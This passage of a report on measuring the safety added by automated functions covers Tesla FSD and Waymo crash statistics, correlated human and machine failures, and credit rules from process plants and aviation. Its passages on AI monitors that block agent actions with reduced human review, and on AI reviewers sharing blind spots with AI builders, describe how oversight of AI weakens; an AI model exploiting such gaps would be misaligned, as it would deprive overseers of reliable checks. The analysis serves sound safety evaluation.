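The evidence for partial automation, which steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision, is much weaker. Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes* reports a comparison of insurance claims for cars with different features, made by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation. Among 2017–19 Nissan Rogues, claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower with automatic braking and collision warning. Among 2013–17 BMWs and Minis, automatic braking accounted for a 13% reduction. Adding partial automation brought no significant further reduction in either group.

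The 8% and 13% are consistent with MITRE's 49% because the claims cover many kinds of crash. If a quarter of claims came from striking the vehicle ahead, halving those would cut the total by about 12%.

The same dilution could hide a benefit from partial automation. IIHS points out that the claims don't show whether the system was in use or what kind of road the car was on. Suppose a system halves the crashes that would otherwise happen while it is on, but those are only a tenth of the car's crashes. Total claims would fall by 5%, which a study could easily miss.

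Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore studied limited-access roads, for which carmakers designed these systems. *Convenience or safety system?* (2024) compares police-reported rear-end and lane-departure crashes per mile on those roads for the same Nissan and BMW models. Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer* reports that this study also found no additional safety benefit.

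The effects of features that carmakers sell together are hard to separate. In one analysis of Nissans, lane centering seemed to reduce insurance losses, but HLDI warned against attributing the reduction to it. Nissan always paired its adaptive cruise control with lane-departure prevention, so the earlier comparisons could have obscured a benefit from the cruise control. MITRE's data also provide little evidence that lane centering helps. Crashes in which a single car left the road were 5% less common with lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance, and 4% less common with lane centering as well.

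Automatic braking and partial automation probably differ in their effect on safety because they divide the work with the driver differently. Automatic braking runs in the background and acts when the driver is late, so it corrects human errors directly. Partial automation takes over driving that most people already do safely, on some of the safest roads, in cars that usually have automatic braking. It may also make the driver less attentive. The cars in these studies date from 2013 to 2019, so the results are weak evidence about newer systems that also drive in cities.

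### Tesla against Tesla

Tesla's claims for FSD are far larger. Executives said in 2025 that it made a car ten times safer than human drivers, according to Reuters (2026), and the company later claimed seven times on its website. Those figures compare FSD with the average US vehicle, but Tesla says that comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas is more direct and statistically valid.

The European application gives that comparison as major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is one in which an airbag or similar restraint fired. The manually driven cars had active safety features such as automatic braking. The last two rows below combine Tesla's figures for the four road types.

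| Road | FSD | Manual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 |
| Arterial roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector roads | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 |
| Local roads | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| All roads, as driven | 0.200 | 0.507 | 0.39 |
| All roads, at the manual road mix | 0.262 | 0.507 | 0.52 |

Drivers drove 63% of their FSD miles on highways, compared with 46% of their manual miles. Correcting for this difference lowers the apparent reduction from 61% to 48%.

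This comparison is Tesla's best evidence. The same kind of sensors record crashes with and without FSD, whether or not anyone calls the police. The baseline includes automatic braking, so the comparison doesn't attribute that benefit to FSD. Minor collisions were also about half as frequent with FSD. Tesla counts crashes regardless of fault, which the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls good practice.

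Some critics point out that the safety record of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the record of a human using FSD. This makes it the right record for measuring how much safety FSD adds, but not for deciding whether the car can drive without a human. Drivers help keep FSD's crash rate low by intervening when it fails. For example, former Tesla workers told Reuters that they had seen videos of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians.

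The main weakness of Tesla's comparison is that drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. In its submission to regulators, Tesla describes the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment", but on its website it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

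At the manual crash rates for each type of road, FSD would have had about 752 major collisions over the miles it drove, but it had 382. Driver choice alone could explain the gap only if people used FSD in conditions about half as risky as those in which they drove manually on the same type of road. That would be a strong preference, but risk varies a great deal between conditions. For example, manually driven Teslas had nearly five times as many major collisions per mile on local roads as on highways.

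The cars also differ, since the FSD figures cover only cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual figures are not limited to those cars. Tesla removed this difference in a separate study of lane changes, in which both groups of cars had Hardware 4 and FSD enabled. FSD had 99% fewer minor collisions per highway lane change than manual driving, compared with 52% fewer per highway mile overall. The 99% seems too large to come from better driving alone. Even with the cars matched, people may change lanes by hand in more urgent situations, for instance to avoid an obstacle, while FSD can often wait for a gap.

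European data are more recent but much sparser. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 4.1 times fewer collisions per kilometre with FSD than in manually driven Teslas across five countries. Adjusting for differences in road mix lowers the figure to about 3.1. This adjusted figure depends on only 12 FSD collisions, 3 of them on highways, so a few more or fewer would change it substantially.

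### Tesla against the average car

The comparison behind the "seven times safer" claim is much weaker. To estimate how often the average US vehicle has a major collision, Tesla used a federal sample of crashes in which a tow truck removed at least one vehicle. For its own cars, it counted only crashes in which a restraint such as an airbag fired, which excludes many milder tow-away crashes.

Tesla defends its use of the tow-away sample by saying that the other federal databases fit worse, since one consists mostly of crashes with only property damage and another covers only deaths. This explains its choice of sample, but not why it counted every crash in it. Reuters found that the sample also records which crashes involved airbags. At Reuters' request, a former NHTSA statistician recalculated an earlier Tesla claim using airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison, and the advantage fell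 from tenfold to about threefold.

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's estimate that the average US vehicle goes 660,000 miles between major collisions. A manually driven Tesla with active safety features goes about 2.2 million. If the choice of which crashes to count inflated the comparison about threefold, the average vehicle would go about 2 million miles between airbag crashes, close to the figure for the manually driven Tesla. FSD's sevenfold advantage would then shrink to a little over twofold, roughly the advantage Tesla found within its own fleet.

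That calculation still favours Tesla because its cars are newer. They average 4.1 years old, against 12.8 for all US vehicles, and many older vehicles lack automatic braking. Underreporting may bias the comparison the other way. Tesla notes that many crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the average vehicle look safer than it is, although drivers probably report a larger share of crashes that set off an airbag.

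### Five seconds or thirty

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. In a June 2026 letter, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected to the shorter limit because dangerous driving by the system can force a driver to switch it off just before a crash (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

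Suppose FSD enters a junction in the wrong lane, the driver takes over, and another car hits them eight seconds later. Tesla's rule counts this as a manual crash, which makes FSD look better and manual driving look worse. But a 30-second rule would also count a crash against FSD if the driver switched it off at a motorway exit and made an unrelated mistake 20 seconds later. NHTSA uses its reports to look for defects, so it can tolerate some irrelevant crashes. Neither limit is clearly right for calculating a crash rate, and Tesla could publish the rates under several limits.

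The five-second limit probably doesn't explain the whole difference between FSD and manual driving within Tesla's fleet. For the FSD rates to match the manual rates, there would have to be about 370 more major FSD collisions, almost as many as Tesla counted, all between five and 30 seconds after the driver or the system switched FSD off.

Tesla could largely avoid this dispute by comparing the crash rate over all miles, FSD and manual, in cars whose owners have FSD with the rate in similar cars whose owners don't. A crash eight seconds after a takeover would then count toward the same rate as a crash with FSD on. If FSD looked safer only because owners took over before the hardest parts of a trip, this overall rate would not fall. If FSD halved the risk in conditions that account for half of a car's crashes, the rate would fall by a quarter. People who pay for FSD may still differ from those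 who don't, so Tesla could also follow the same owners before and after they get it.

The senators also point out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Within Tesla's fleet, missing reports distort the ratio only if they are more common in one of the two groups being compared. In the comparison with the average US vehicle, they can only make Tesla look safer, because the federal data don't depend on the car's own transmitter.

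Outsiders have little means of checking Tesla's safety claims. According to Lambert, Tesla withholds the description of what happened from nearly all its federal crash reports as confidential, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. The senators asked NHTSA why it allows this. They also asked whether the agency had evaluated Tesla's claims, requested the underlying data, or examined the five-second rule and the possible gaps in automatic reporting.

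### Waymo and the missing driver

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to supervise them, so their crash rate measures the function alone. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares them with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, a 68% reduction.

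This estimate of L_H − L_AI is good evidence for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis. It doesn't measure how much safer a driver would be with Waymo's software assisting, since the driver might correct some of the software's mistakes or stop paying attention.

The hard part of the study was making the crash counts comparable. Self-driving companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, which left 736 crashes across several companies. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if someone only complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars.

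Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, where the human rate would have produced about 203. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 driverless Waymo crashes, about a quarter of all the crashes they excluded across all companies, which seems unlikely. Accounting only for chance variation, the reduction is between about 60% and 76%.

The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and drowsy ones, and many of the drivers had cars without automatic braking. An alert driver in a new car would crash less often, so Waymo's advantage would be smaller. But Waymo's cars struck the vehicle ahead 91% less often per mile than humans did. If automatic braking halved the human rate of such crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 82% lower.

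Other drivers also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often. How a car drives can therefore affect the crashes that quasi-induced exposure uses as a control. For Waymo, that method would give an odds ratio of 0.09/0.60 = 0.15 for striking crashes and understate the 91% reduction as 85%.

### What a net crash rate hides

Koopman and the law professor William Widen have argued that a lower overall crash rate is not enough to make an automated vehicle acceptably safe, partly because it can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose a function cuts crashes between cars from 90 to 40 but raises crashes with pedestrians from 10 to 20. The total falls from 100 to 60, a risk ratio of 0.6, but the risk to pedestrians, who didn't choose the function, doubles.

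The automatic-braking data show no such shift, but the benefits varied by crash type. MITRE found a 49% reduction in crashes with the vehicle ahead, but pedestrian automatic braking reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles by only 9%. Ordinary automatic braking also worked less well when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle. Waymo's average combines different results from each city. It had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, its crash rate was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

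Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. Former Tesla workers told Reuters that FSD had failed to stop for school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. Passing a stopped bus puts children at risk, but it enters the crash data only if the car hits someone. The two senators want NHTSA to require companies to report incidents involving school buses, obstruction of emergency vehicles and traffic violations, along with how many miles their cars drive.

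## Crediting human and machine without counting the same safety twice

An evaluator can get separate figures for the operator and the function from silent runs, trials and crash records. To argue that the whole system is safe, a team then has to decide how much *credit*, or risk reduction, to assign to each safeguard. Multiplying the miss rates is easy, but in the running example it understates the harm. The operator misses 20% of hazards and the function misses 30%, so multiplying gives 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 60 of the 1,000 hazards. In the silent run, both missed 100, so there would be 100 harms even if the operator acted on every alert.

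Evaluators count the same safety twice when they treat safeguards that tend to fail together as independent. They also do so when they include a human in the baseline and then add the same human as a separate safeguard, or when they credit a machine with its record under human supervision and then remove the human.

### Why the same cases defeat both

The correct calculation adds a term for dependence:

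joint miss probability = operator's miss rate × function's miss rate + covariance

In the example, 0.10 = 0.06 + 0.04. The *covariance* of 0.04 measures how much the operator's and the function's chances of missing a hazard rise and fall together from case to case. It is zero if hazards that are hard for the operator are no harder than average for the function.

The usual explanation of this dependence comes from software engineering. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee modelled what happens when separate teams write programs to the same specification, in the hope that the others will be right when one is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains that their model gives every input a difficulty, which is the probability that a program fails on it. Even if the teams never communicate, their programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone.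 John Knight and Nancy Leveson later tested 27 independently written programs and found this pattern.

Suppose the hazards in the running example come in two levels of difficulty.

| Hazards | Number | Operator misses | Function misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 80 (10%) | 160 (20%) | 16 (2%) |
| Hard | 200 | 120 (60%) | 140 (70%) | 84 (42%) |
| All | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |

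Within each level the misses are independent, so multiplying the miss rates gives the right answer (10% of 20% is 2%, and 60% of 70% is 42%). Multiplying fails only for the averages in the last row, which don't show that a fifth of the hazards produce 84 of the 100 joint misses. An evaluator who could sort cases by difficulty could multiply within each group, but what makes a case hard for both the human and the machine is seldom obvious in advance.

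The covariance can also be negative. If two safeguards work in very different ways, each may catch the hazards the other misses. If the operator misses 20% of hazards and the function misses 30%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, so the function might catch everything the operator misses or none of it.

### An AI that checks for laboratory hazards

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) also multiplies the human and AI miss rates. Radpour objects to a study that judged AI models unsafe for laboratory use because they did not identify more than 70% of hazards. He argues that such a model could still make a laboratory safer, since human researchers miss hazards too, and that evaluators should measure how much safer the laboratory becomes. That is the right thing to measure, but the paper only projects it. A researcher who catches 80% of hazards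 and an AI that catches 70% would together miss 6%, a gain of 14 percentage points over the researcher alone. For a tired researcher who catches only half, the projected gain is 35 points.

Radpour argues that an AI's errors should be largely unrelated to human lapses because an AI doesn't get tired, develop tunnel vision in an emergency or grow used to bad practice, but does not measure whether the errors are independent. The argument is plausible for lapses, since a tired researcher may overlook an open flame that the AI would spot easily. But people also miss hazards that are obscure, and an AI working from the same written procedure may miss them too if the procedure doesn't mention them.

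The paper also cites a medical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is evidence that the AI helped, but not that its errors were independent of the doctors'. An independent AI that missed 55% of cases could have produced the same drop, and so could a much more accurate one that mostly failed on the cases the doctors also got wrong.

The ratings that Shi and colleagues collected on tasks resembling AI oversight allow a direct check of whether human and AI errors are independent. People working alone were wrong on 37.5% of all questions but on 63.3% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. If the errors had been independent, those two figures would have been about equal. Human and AI were both wrong about 1.7 times as often as you would expect from multiplying their error rates. With Sonnet's help, people were wrong on 38.3% of all questions and 79.4% of those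 Sonnet got wrong, which raises the ratio to 2.1.

The two ratios may not apply to laboratories, because Shi and colleagues chose questions that models often get wrong. But the results are good reason to doubt Radpour's assumption that an AI's errors stay largely uncorrelated with people's when it only advises them. Radpour recognises that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI uncritically, and that the gain depends on people acting on its warnings, but the projected gains include neither effect.

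### AI builders and AI reviewers

Dependence may be stronger still when one AI model writes software and another reviews it. Ghanem points out that safety standards judge a reviewer's independence by organisation, such as whether the reviewer works for a different company. Two companies can meet that standard and still use the same model, or models trained on much the same public code. Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence directly:

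coincident-failure ratio = reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own flaws / reviewer's miss rate on flaws planted independently

A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the reviewer is more likely to miss the builder's own flaws than planted ones. Suppose a builder leaves a flaw in 5% of its programs, and the reviewer misses 20% of planted flaws but 40% of the builder's own. The ratio is 2, and 2% of programs go out with an undetected flaw instead of the 1% expected under independence. In the running example, the function misses 50% of the hazards that the operator misses but only 30% of all hazards, so the comparable ratio is 50%/30% = 1.67.

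Ghanem describes two experiments from 2026 that bear on the question, but reports no new one. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's test with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The programs often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so using several programs helped even though they were not independent. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that a vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed.

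Those experiments compare builders only with other builders, so they don't show whether a reviewing model misses the flaws that a similar building model creates. The full claim, which covers models that build, defend and test software, is plausible, but Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis. Ghanem also cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which would make it harder to find an independent reviewer.

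If the planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, the ratio will be high even if builder and reviewer share no special blind spots. A low ratio also doesn't mean that a reviewer is good. A reviewer that misses 60% of both kinds of flaw has a ratio of 1 but is less useful than one that misses 20% of the builder's flaws and 10% of planted ones, which has a ratio of 2. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of flaw and again after every model update.

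A human reviewer who reads the AI's verdict first may adopt its assumptions, so adding a reviewer doesn't guarantee independence. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the verdict. A team could test whether this helps by randomising the order and comparing the ratios.

### Modelling a reader and a machine as a pair

More than 20 years earlier, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi at City University London worked on the same problem in breast screening. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003), they considered a program that marks suspicious features on a mammogram for a human reader. They first treated the reader and program as two detectors working in parallel. A cancer goes unnoticed only if both overlook it, and the probability of that is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of their misses. The reader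 alone then decides whether to recall the patient. If 10% of cancers go unnoticed by both and the reader wrongly dismisses 5% of the rest, the pair misses 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14.5% of cancers.

That model needs the reader to study the image before looking at the program's marks, and to judge a feature in the same way whoever noticed it. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers reliably do either. They therefore proposed a second model, which makes no assumption about how the program influences the reader:

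reader's miss rate = P(program right) × P(reader misses, given program right) + P(program wrong) × P(reader misses, given program wrong)

For the running example's trial, this gives 0.7 × (20/700) + 0.3 × (130/300) = 0.15, which matches the 150 of 1,000 hazards that operators missed with the function on. The reliance effect needs no separate term because the 130 misses already include it.

Strigini and colleagues used invented but realistic figures to show how the second model can guide design.

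| Cancers | Share in practice | Program misses | Reader misses if program is right | Reader misses if program is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these figures, readers miss 18.9% of cancers. Suppose the developers can cut the program's misses tenfold on either the easy or the difficult cancers, but not both. Improving it on the easy ones reduces the program's miss rate from 10.4% to 4.7%, yet readers still miss 18.7%. Improving it on the difficult ones reduces the program's miss rate only to 6.7%, but readers then miss 17.1%. Developers who looked only at standalone performance would wrongly choose to improve it on the easy cancers. Even with a perfect program, readers would miss 16.6%, unless the program also changed how they respond to its marks.

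The prediction depends on why readers do so much worse when the program fails. They may be relying on its marks, in which case better marks will help. But the "difficult" group may also contain especially hard cancers that both reader and program would miss anyway. In that case, marking more of them might help less than the model predicts. Strigini and colleagues note that separating these explanations could require trials too large to run. They also warn that readers may pay less attention as the program improves.

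How much a program helps can also depend on who uses it. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 people read 180 mammograms with and without computer help. The help improved the decisions of readers who were worse at telling cancers from harmless features, but hindered the better readers. A single credit for the program, averaged over all readers, would therefore be too low for the weaker readers and too high for the better ones.

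### One person in two roles

Suppose a team measures 160 harms in the running example's trial and then argues that its reviewers, who catch 80% of hazards, will reduce these to 32. This counts the reviewers twice, because they were the operators in the trial and 150 of the 160 harms come from hazards they had already let through. Another person checking independently might prevent some of those 150 harms, but the team would have to measure how many.

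Chemical and fuel plants have formal rules against counting the same safety twice. Their engineers use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). They multiply the yearly frequency of an event that could start an accident by each safeguard's probability of failure, then compare the result with a target. This multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent of each other and of whatever started the event.

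Operators often fail that test because they both run the process and guard against its dangers. In 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at England's Buncefield fuel depot, and its vapour exploded. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) describes how operators there typically worked out the free space in a tank, watched it fill and stopped the flow. The same operators also checked tank levels and responded to alarms. An operator who overestimated the free space could get both jobs wrong as a result. After the accident, an electromechanical safeguard was added as a final layer of protection.

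Chambers worked for the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE refuses credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, acts through equipment belonging to another safeguard, or has other demands on their time. After the Buncefield explosion, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined the industry's calculations and found that companies handled such dependencies inconsistently.

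LOPA generally lets engineers credit a human response once in each accident scenario, with an assumed failure probability of 0.1. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, by Stack and Delanoy, describes Dow Chemical's tool for checking this credit. The tool can show whether one such credit is reasonable, but it isn't designed to justify two. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, by the consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), adds that an operator whose error started the event gets no credit for correcting it, because the tiredness, distraction or poor instructions behind the error may still be present. The consultants accept the 0.1 without further calculation only if one person can respond alone, has at least 15 minutes and clear instructions, and can see whether the response is working. The Cadillac's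 driver would not qualify because the warning came only about three seconds ahead.

Even people who teach these rules can find them difficult to apply. In one example, Bridges and colleagues describe an operator who fails to switch away from a storage tank that is running low. They give no credit for the alarm on the gauge that the operator was already using, but would credit an alarm from a separate transmitter if operators had more than an hour to respond and practised the response every year. The separate transmitter solves the problem of the shared gauge, but if the same operator would answer the new alarm, crediting it seems to break their own rule.

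A shared gauge can make spills much more frequent. Suppose a tank starts to overfill once a year, and the operator and an automatic shut-off each fail to stop it one time in ten. If their failures are independent, multiplying the rates gives one spill every 100 years. But suppose both rely on a gauge that sticks in 5% of overfills, which accounts for half of each safeguard's failures. Both then fail together in at least 5% of overfills, and the plant can expect a spill about every 19 years.

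Carmakers credit the human differently. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, they classify each possible malfunction by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and by its *controllability*, or how readily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A malfunction that could kill people in everyday driving normally requires the strictest development level, D. If at least 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, the requirement falls to level C, and if at least 99% could, to level B.

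The driver's ability to cope has then already lowered the carmaker's requirement, so listing "the driver takes over" as an extra safeguard against the same malfunction would count the driver twice. The first credit also needs good evidence. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can cope, a carmaker would need 29 test drivers in a row to succeed, and to show 99% it would need 299. Because of the reliance effect, those drivers should be as used to the system as its owners will be. A carmaker can't claim this credit for a car with no driver, although other road users may still be able to avoid some of the harm.

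### A record earned under supervision

In the running example, a team might treat the joint system's 160 harms as the function's own record and remove the operator, but the function alone leaves about 300. Waymo avoided this mistake with its early test cars by also simulating them without their operators. With operators on board, the cars had 19 contacts, compared with 46 in simulation, so using the first figure to predict driverless performance would have underestimated contacts by a factor of more than two. Tesla's crash statistics for supervised driving have the same limitation, because they measure the software and the driver together.

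Human supervision may also be withdrawn gradually. Suppose a team that runs AI agents lets the monitor block actions by itself and has reviewers check only a random half of the actions. The checked half would still produce about 80 harms. The other half contains 500 hazards, of which the monitor misses 150, so the total rises from about 160 to about 230, not counting any harm from needless blocks. The monitor's software is the same, so a report that gave only its version and past record would not reveal the change. A supervised record therefore needs to state how many people were supervising, what they saw and how often they stepped in. If the team plans to reduce any of these, it needs to know how the monitor performs alone on the cases that people caught.

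### When to refuse credit

ICAO avoids the problem of dependence by giving collision avoidance systems no credit when it judges whether air traffic control is safe. According to ICAO's *Historical and Future Role of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* (2003), the controllers and procedures that keep aircraft apart must reach the required level of safety without these systems. Suppose a plan for closer spacing would raise collision risk to twice the permitted limit. The plan would fail under ICAO's rule, even though the onboard collision avoidance system TCAS cuts that risk about fivefold in European service and would bring the actual risk well under the limit.

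In Carpenter's procedure, planners first decide whether a change is safe without collision avoidance, then check whether collision avoidance would still reduce risk after the change. If it would not, they should switch it off in that airspace rather than give up a safe and useful change.

One reason for the rule is that the two safeguards aren't fully independent. Both use the altitude that each aircraft reports, so one faulty altimeter can mislead both the controller and TCAS. ICAO accepts some sharing of this kind as unavoidable. But its experts rejected a proposal to give TCAS more information to reduce needless alerts, because errors in that information could have made both safeguards fail at once.

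Multiplying also doesn't account for safeguards interfering with each other. In both a near-collision in January 2001 and a fatal collision in July 2002, one of the crews followed the controller's instruction instead of the TCAS advisory. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003 to require pilots to follow the advisory if the two conflict.

The rule also stops planners from using the safety TCAS adds to justify putting aircraft closer together. If they reduced spacing until the risk with TCAS was as high as it used to be without it, TCAS would still prevent most of the collisions that would otherwise happen, but passengers would be no safer than before. The airspace would hold more aircraft, and a failure of TCAS would be much more dangerous.

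However, refusing to credit a partly dependent safeguard ignores the harm it still prevents. Brooker (2004), in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets*, calls a similar European policy wrong. That policy required air traffic systems to meet their safety target without counting aids such as short-term conflict alert, which warns controllers when aircraft are getting too close. In industry, strict independence rules combined with cautious estimates of failure rates can make a plant look much more dangerous than it is. Its owner may then spend heavily on a safeguard that adds little, instead of reducing a greater risk elsewhere.

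Jin and Summers (2016) argue in *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* that treating partly dependent safeguards as independent is too optimistic, while ignoring the protection they give is too pessimistic. In a gas pipeline example, they combine a diagram of how an accident could unfold with diagrams of how each safeguard could fail, and calculate the risk from all of them together. This lets them account for components that safeguards share and for common causes that can make separate equipment fail at the same time.

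For the overfilling tank, the predicted spill rate is one every 100 years if both safeguards get full credit and one every 10 years if only one does, while the correct figure is about one every 19 years. Refusing the second credit makes spills look almost twice as frequent as they are, and allowing it in full makes them look about five times rarer. When a team can't measure the dependence between safeguards, refusing the second credit is usually the safer mistake, provided nobody removes a useful safeguard just because it earns no credit.

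When the team does have the data, it can give the first safeguard full credit and credit the second only for the hazards the first misses. In the running example, the operator catches 80% of hazards, and the function catches 50% of the rest. If the team counts the function first, the function catches 70% of hazards, and the operator catches 67% of the rest. Either order leaves 100 misses, whereas combining the 80% with the 70% incorrectly gives 60.

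These credits come from the silent run, in which people could not see the alerts. A team about to switch the function on should instead use the trial's figures, which reflect over-reliance and ignored alerts, and should also account for the harm from false alarms.

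## Combining the estimates and checking a safety claim

A team that has measured the parts of the problem separately can combine them in one sum:

harms with the function = harms without it − useful alerts heeded + hazards newly missed + harms from false alarms

In the running example, this gives 200 − 80 + 30 + 10 = 160 harms per 100,000 cases, a risk ratio of 0.80.

| Input | Value | Method that supplies it |
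|---|---|---|
| Harms with the operator alone | 200 | Silent run with unflagged cases checked, or the trial group without the function |
| Operator misses that the function catches in time | 100 | Silent run |
| Share of those alerts that operators heed | 80% | Trial |
| Hazards newly missed | 30 | Trial or planted hazards, with operators who are used to the function |
| Harms from false alarms | 10 | Trial, or simulation and incident records if these harms are rare |

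The sum is useful to teams that can't run a trial large enough to measure the 160 directly. It works only if every input describes the same operators, cases and existing safeguards. Using the function's standalone catch rate of 70%, for example, would give a misleading risk ratio of 0.64.

### Which input to study next

All of these inputs are uncertain. The next table varies two of them and keeps the harms from false alarms at 10.

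| Useful alerts heeded | Hazards newly missed | Harms | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 130 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 10 | 160 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 30 | 160 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 60 | 180 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 60 | 210 | 1.05 |

The software is identical in every row, but at a ratio of 1.05 it does more harm than good.

To choose the next study, the evaluator can vary one input at a time. Moving the heeded alerts from 60 to 90 changes the total by 30 harms, while moving the new misses from 10 to 60 changes it by 50, so the next study should measure new misses. It need not be large, because about 370 planted hazards per group, of the kind that trigger no alert, would be enough to detect the rise in misses from 33% to 43%.

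A study is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If operators heed 80 alerts, new misses would have to reach 70 before the function stopped helping, which is outside the plausible range. A buyer who wants any improvement could therefore skip the study. It could still change the decision of a buyer who needs a ratio below 0.85 to justify the cost, because 40 new misses would be too many to meet that threshold.

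The best and worst combinations may also be less likely than they look. Operators who trust the function may heed 90 alerts but miss 60 more hazards, for a ratio of 0.90, while sceptical operators may heed only 60 alerts but miss 10 more hazards, for a ratio of 0.80. The evaluator should measure both inputs in the same people, since combining the alerts one group heeds with the hazards another group misses could produce a ratio that applies to neither.

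### How little a clean record proves

Many teams have no trial to cite, only a period of use in which nothing went wrong. If the true rate is r events per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after n event-free miles is about 3/n.

In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Dividing 3 by 380,000 gives an upper bound of 7.9 notable incidents per million miles. The human drivers in the IIHS study of Waymo had 4.06 crashes per million miles. If "notable incidents" meant crashes of the kind counted in that study, drivers with that crash rate would have about a one-in-five chance of having none in 380,000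 miles.

But Tesla's statement does not define "notable". Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, counters that government documents listed at least 17 incidents by May. Dow does not say how many involved unsupervised cars, and many may have involved supervised ones. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), a safety monitor was in the car for all but 380,000 of the 2.5 million miles customers had travelled in the robotaxis.

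Some of the crashes are so minor that whether they count depends on the definition used. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes one in Dallas in which a car turned into a parking entrance and hit a metal chain. In Houston, a remote operator steered a car onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. If one such crash counted and had happened during the 380,000 miles, the upper bound would rise from 7.9 to 12.5 per million miles. The Houston crash also shows that a car with no supervisor on board can still have human help, so a clean record may be partly due to remote staff.

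More miles would lower the bound, provided it is clear which miles are counted. If the million unsupervised miles that Tesla announced in September were all clean, the bound would fall to 3 per million. In December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not tell in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* whether that total included supervised driving or testing before the paid service began.

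A record without harm only puts an upper bound on the harm rate with the function, so measuring added safety still requires the operator's rate alone as a baseline. In the running example, that baseline is 0.2% of cases. After 1,000 cases without harm, the upper bound with the function is 0.3%, so the function could still be making things worse. Lowering the bound to 0.2% takes 1,500 cases without harm. But the joint system, whose true rate is 0.16%, would get through 1,500 cases without harm only 9% of the time, so a function that helps modestly will usually fail this test.

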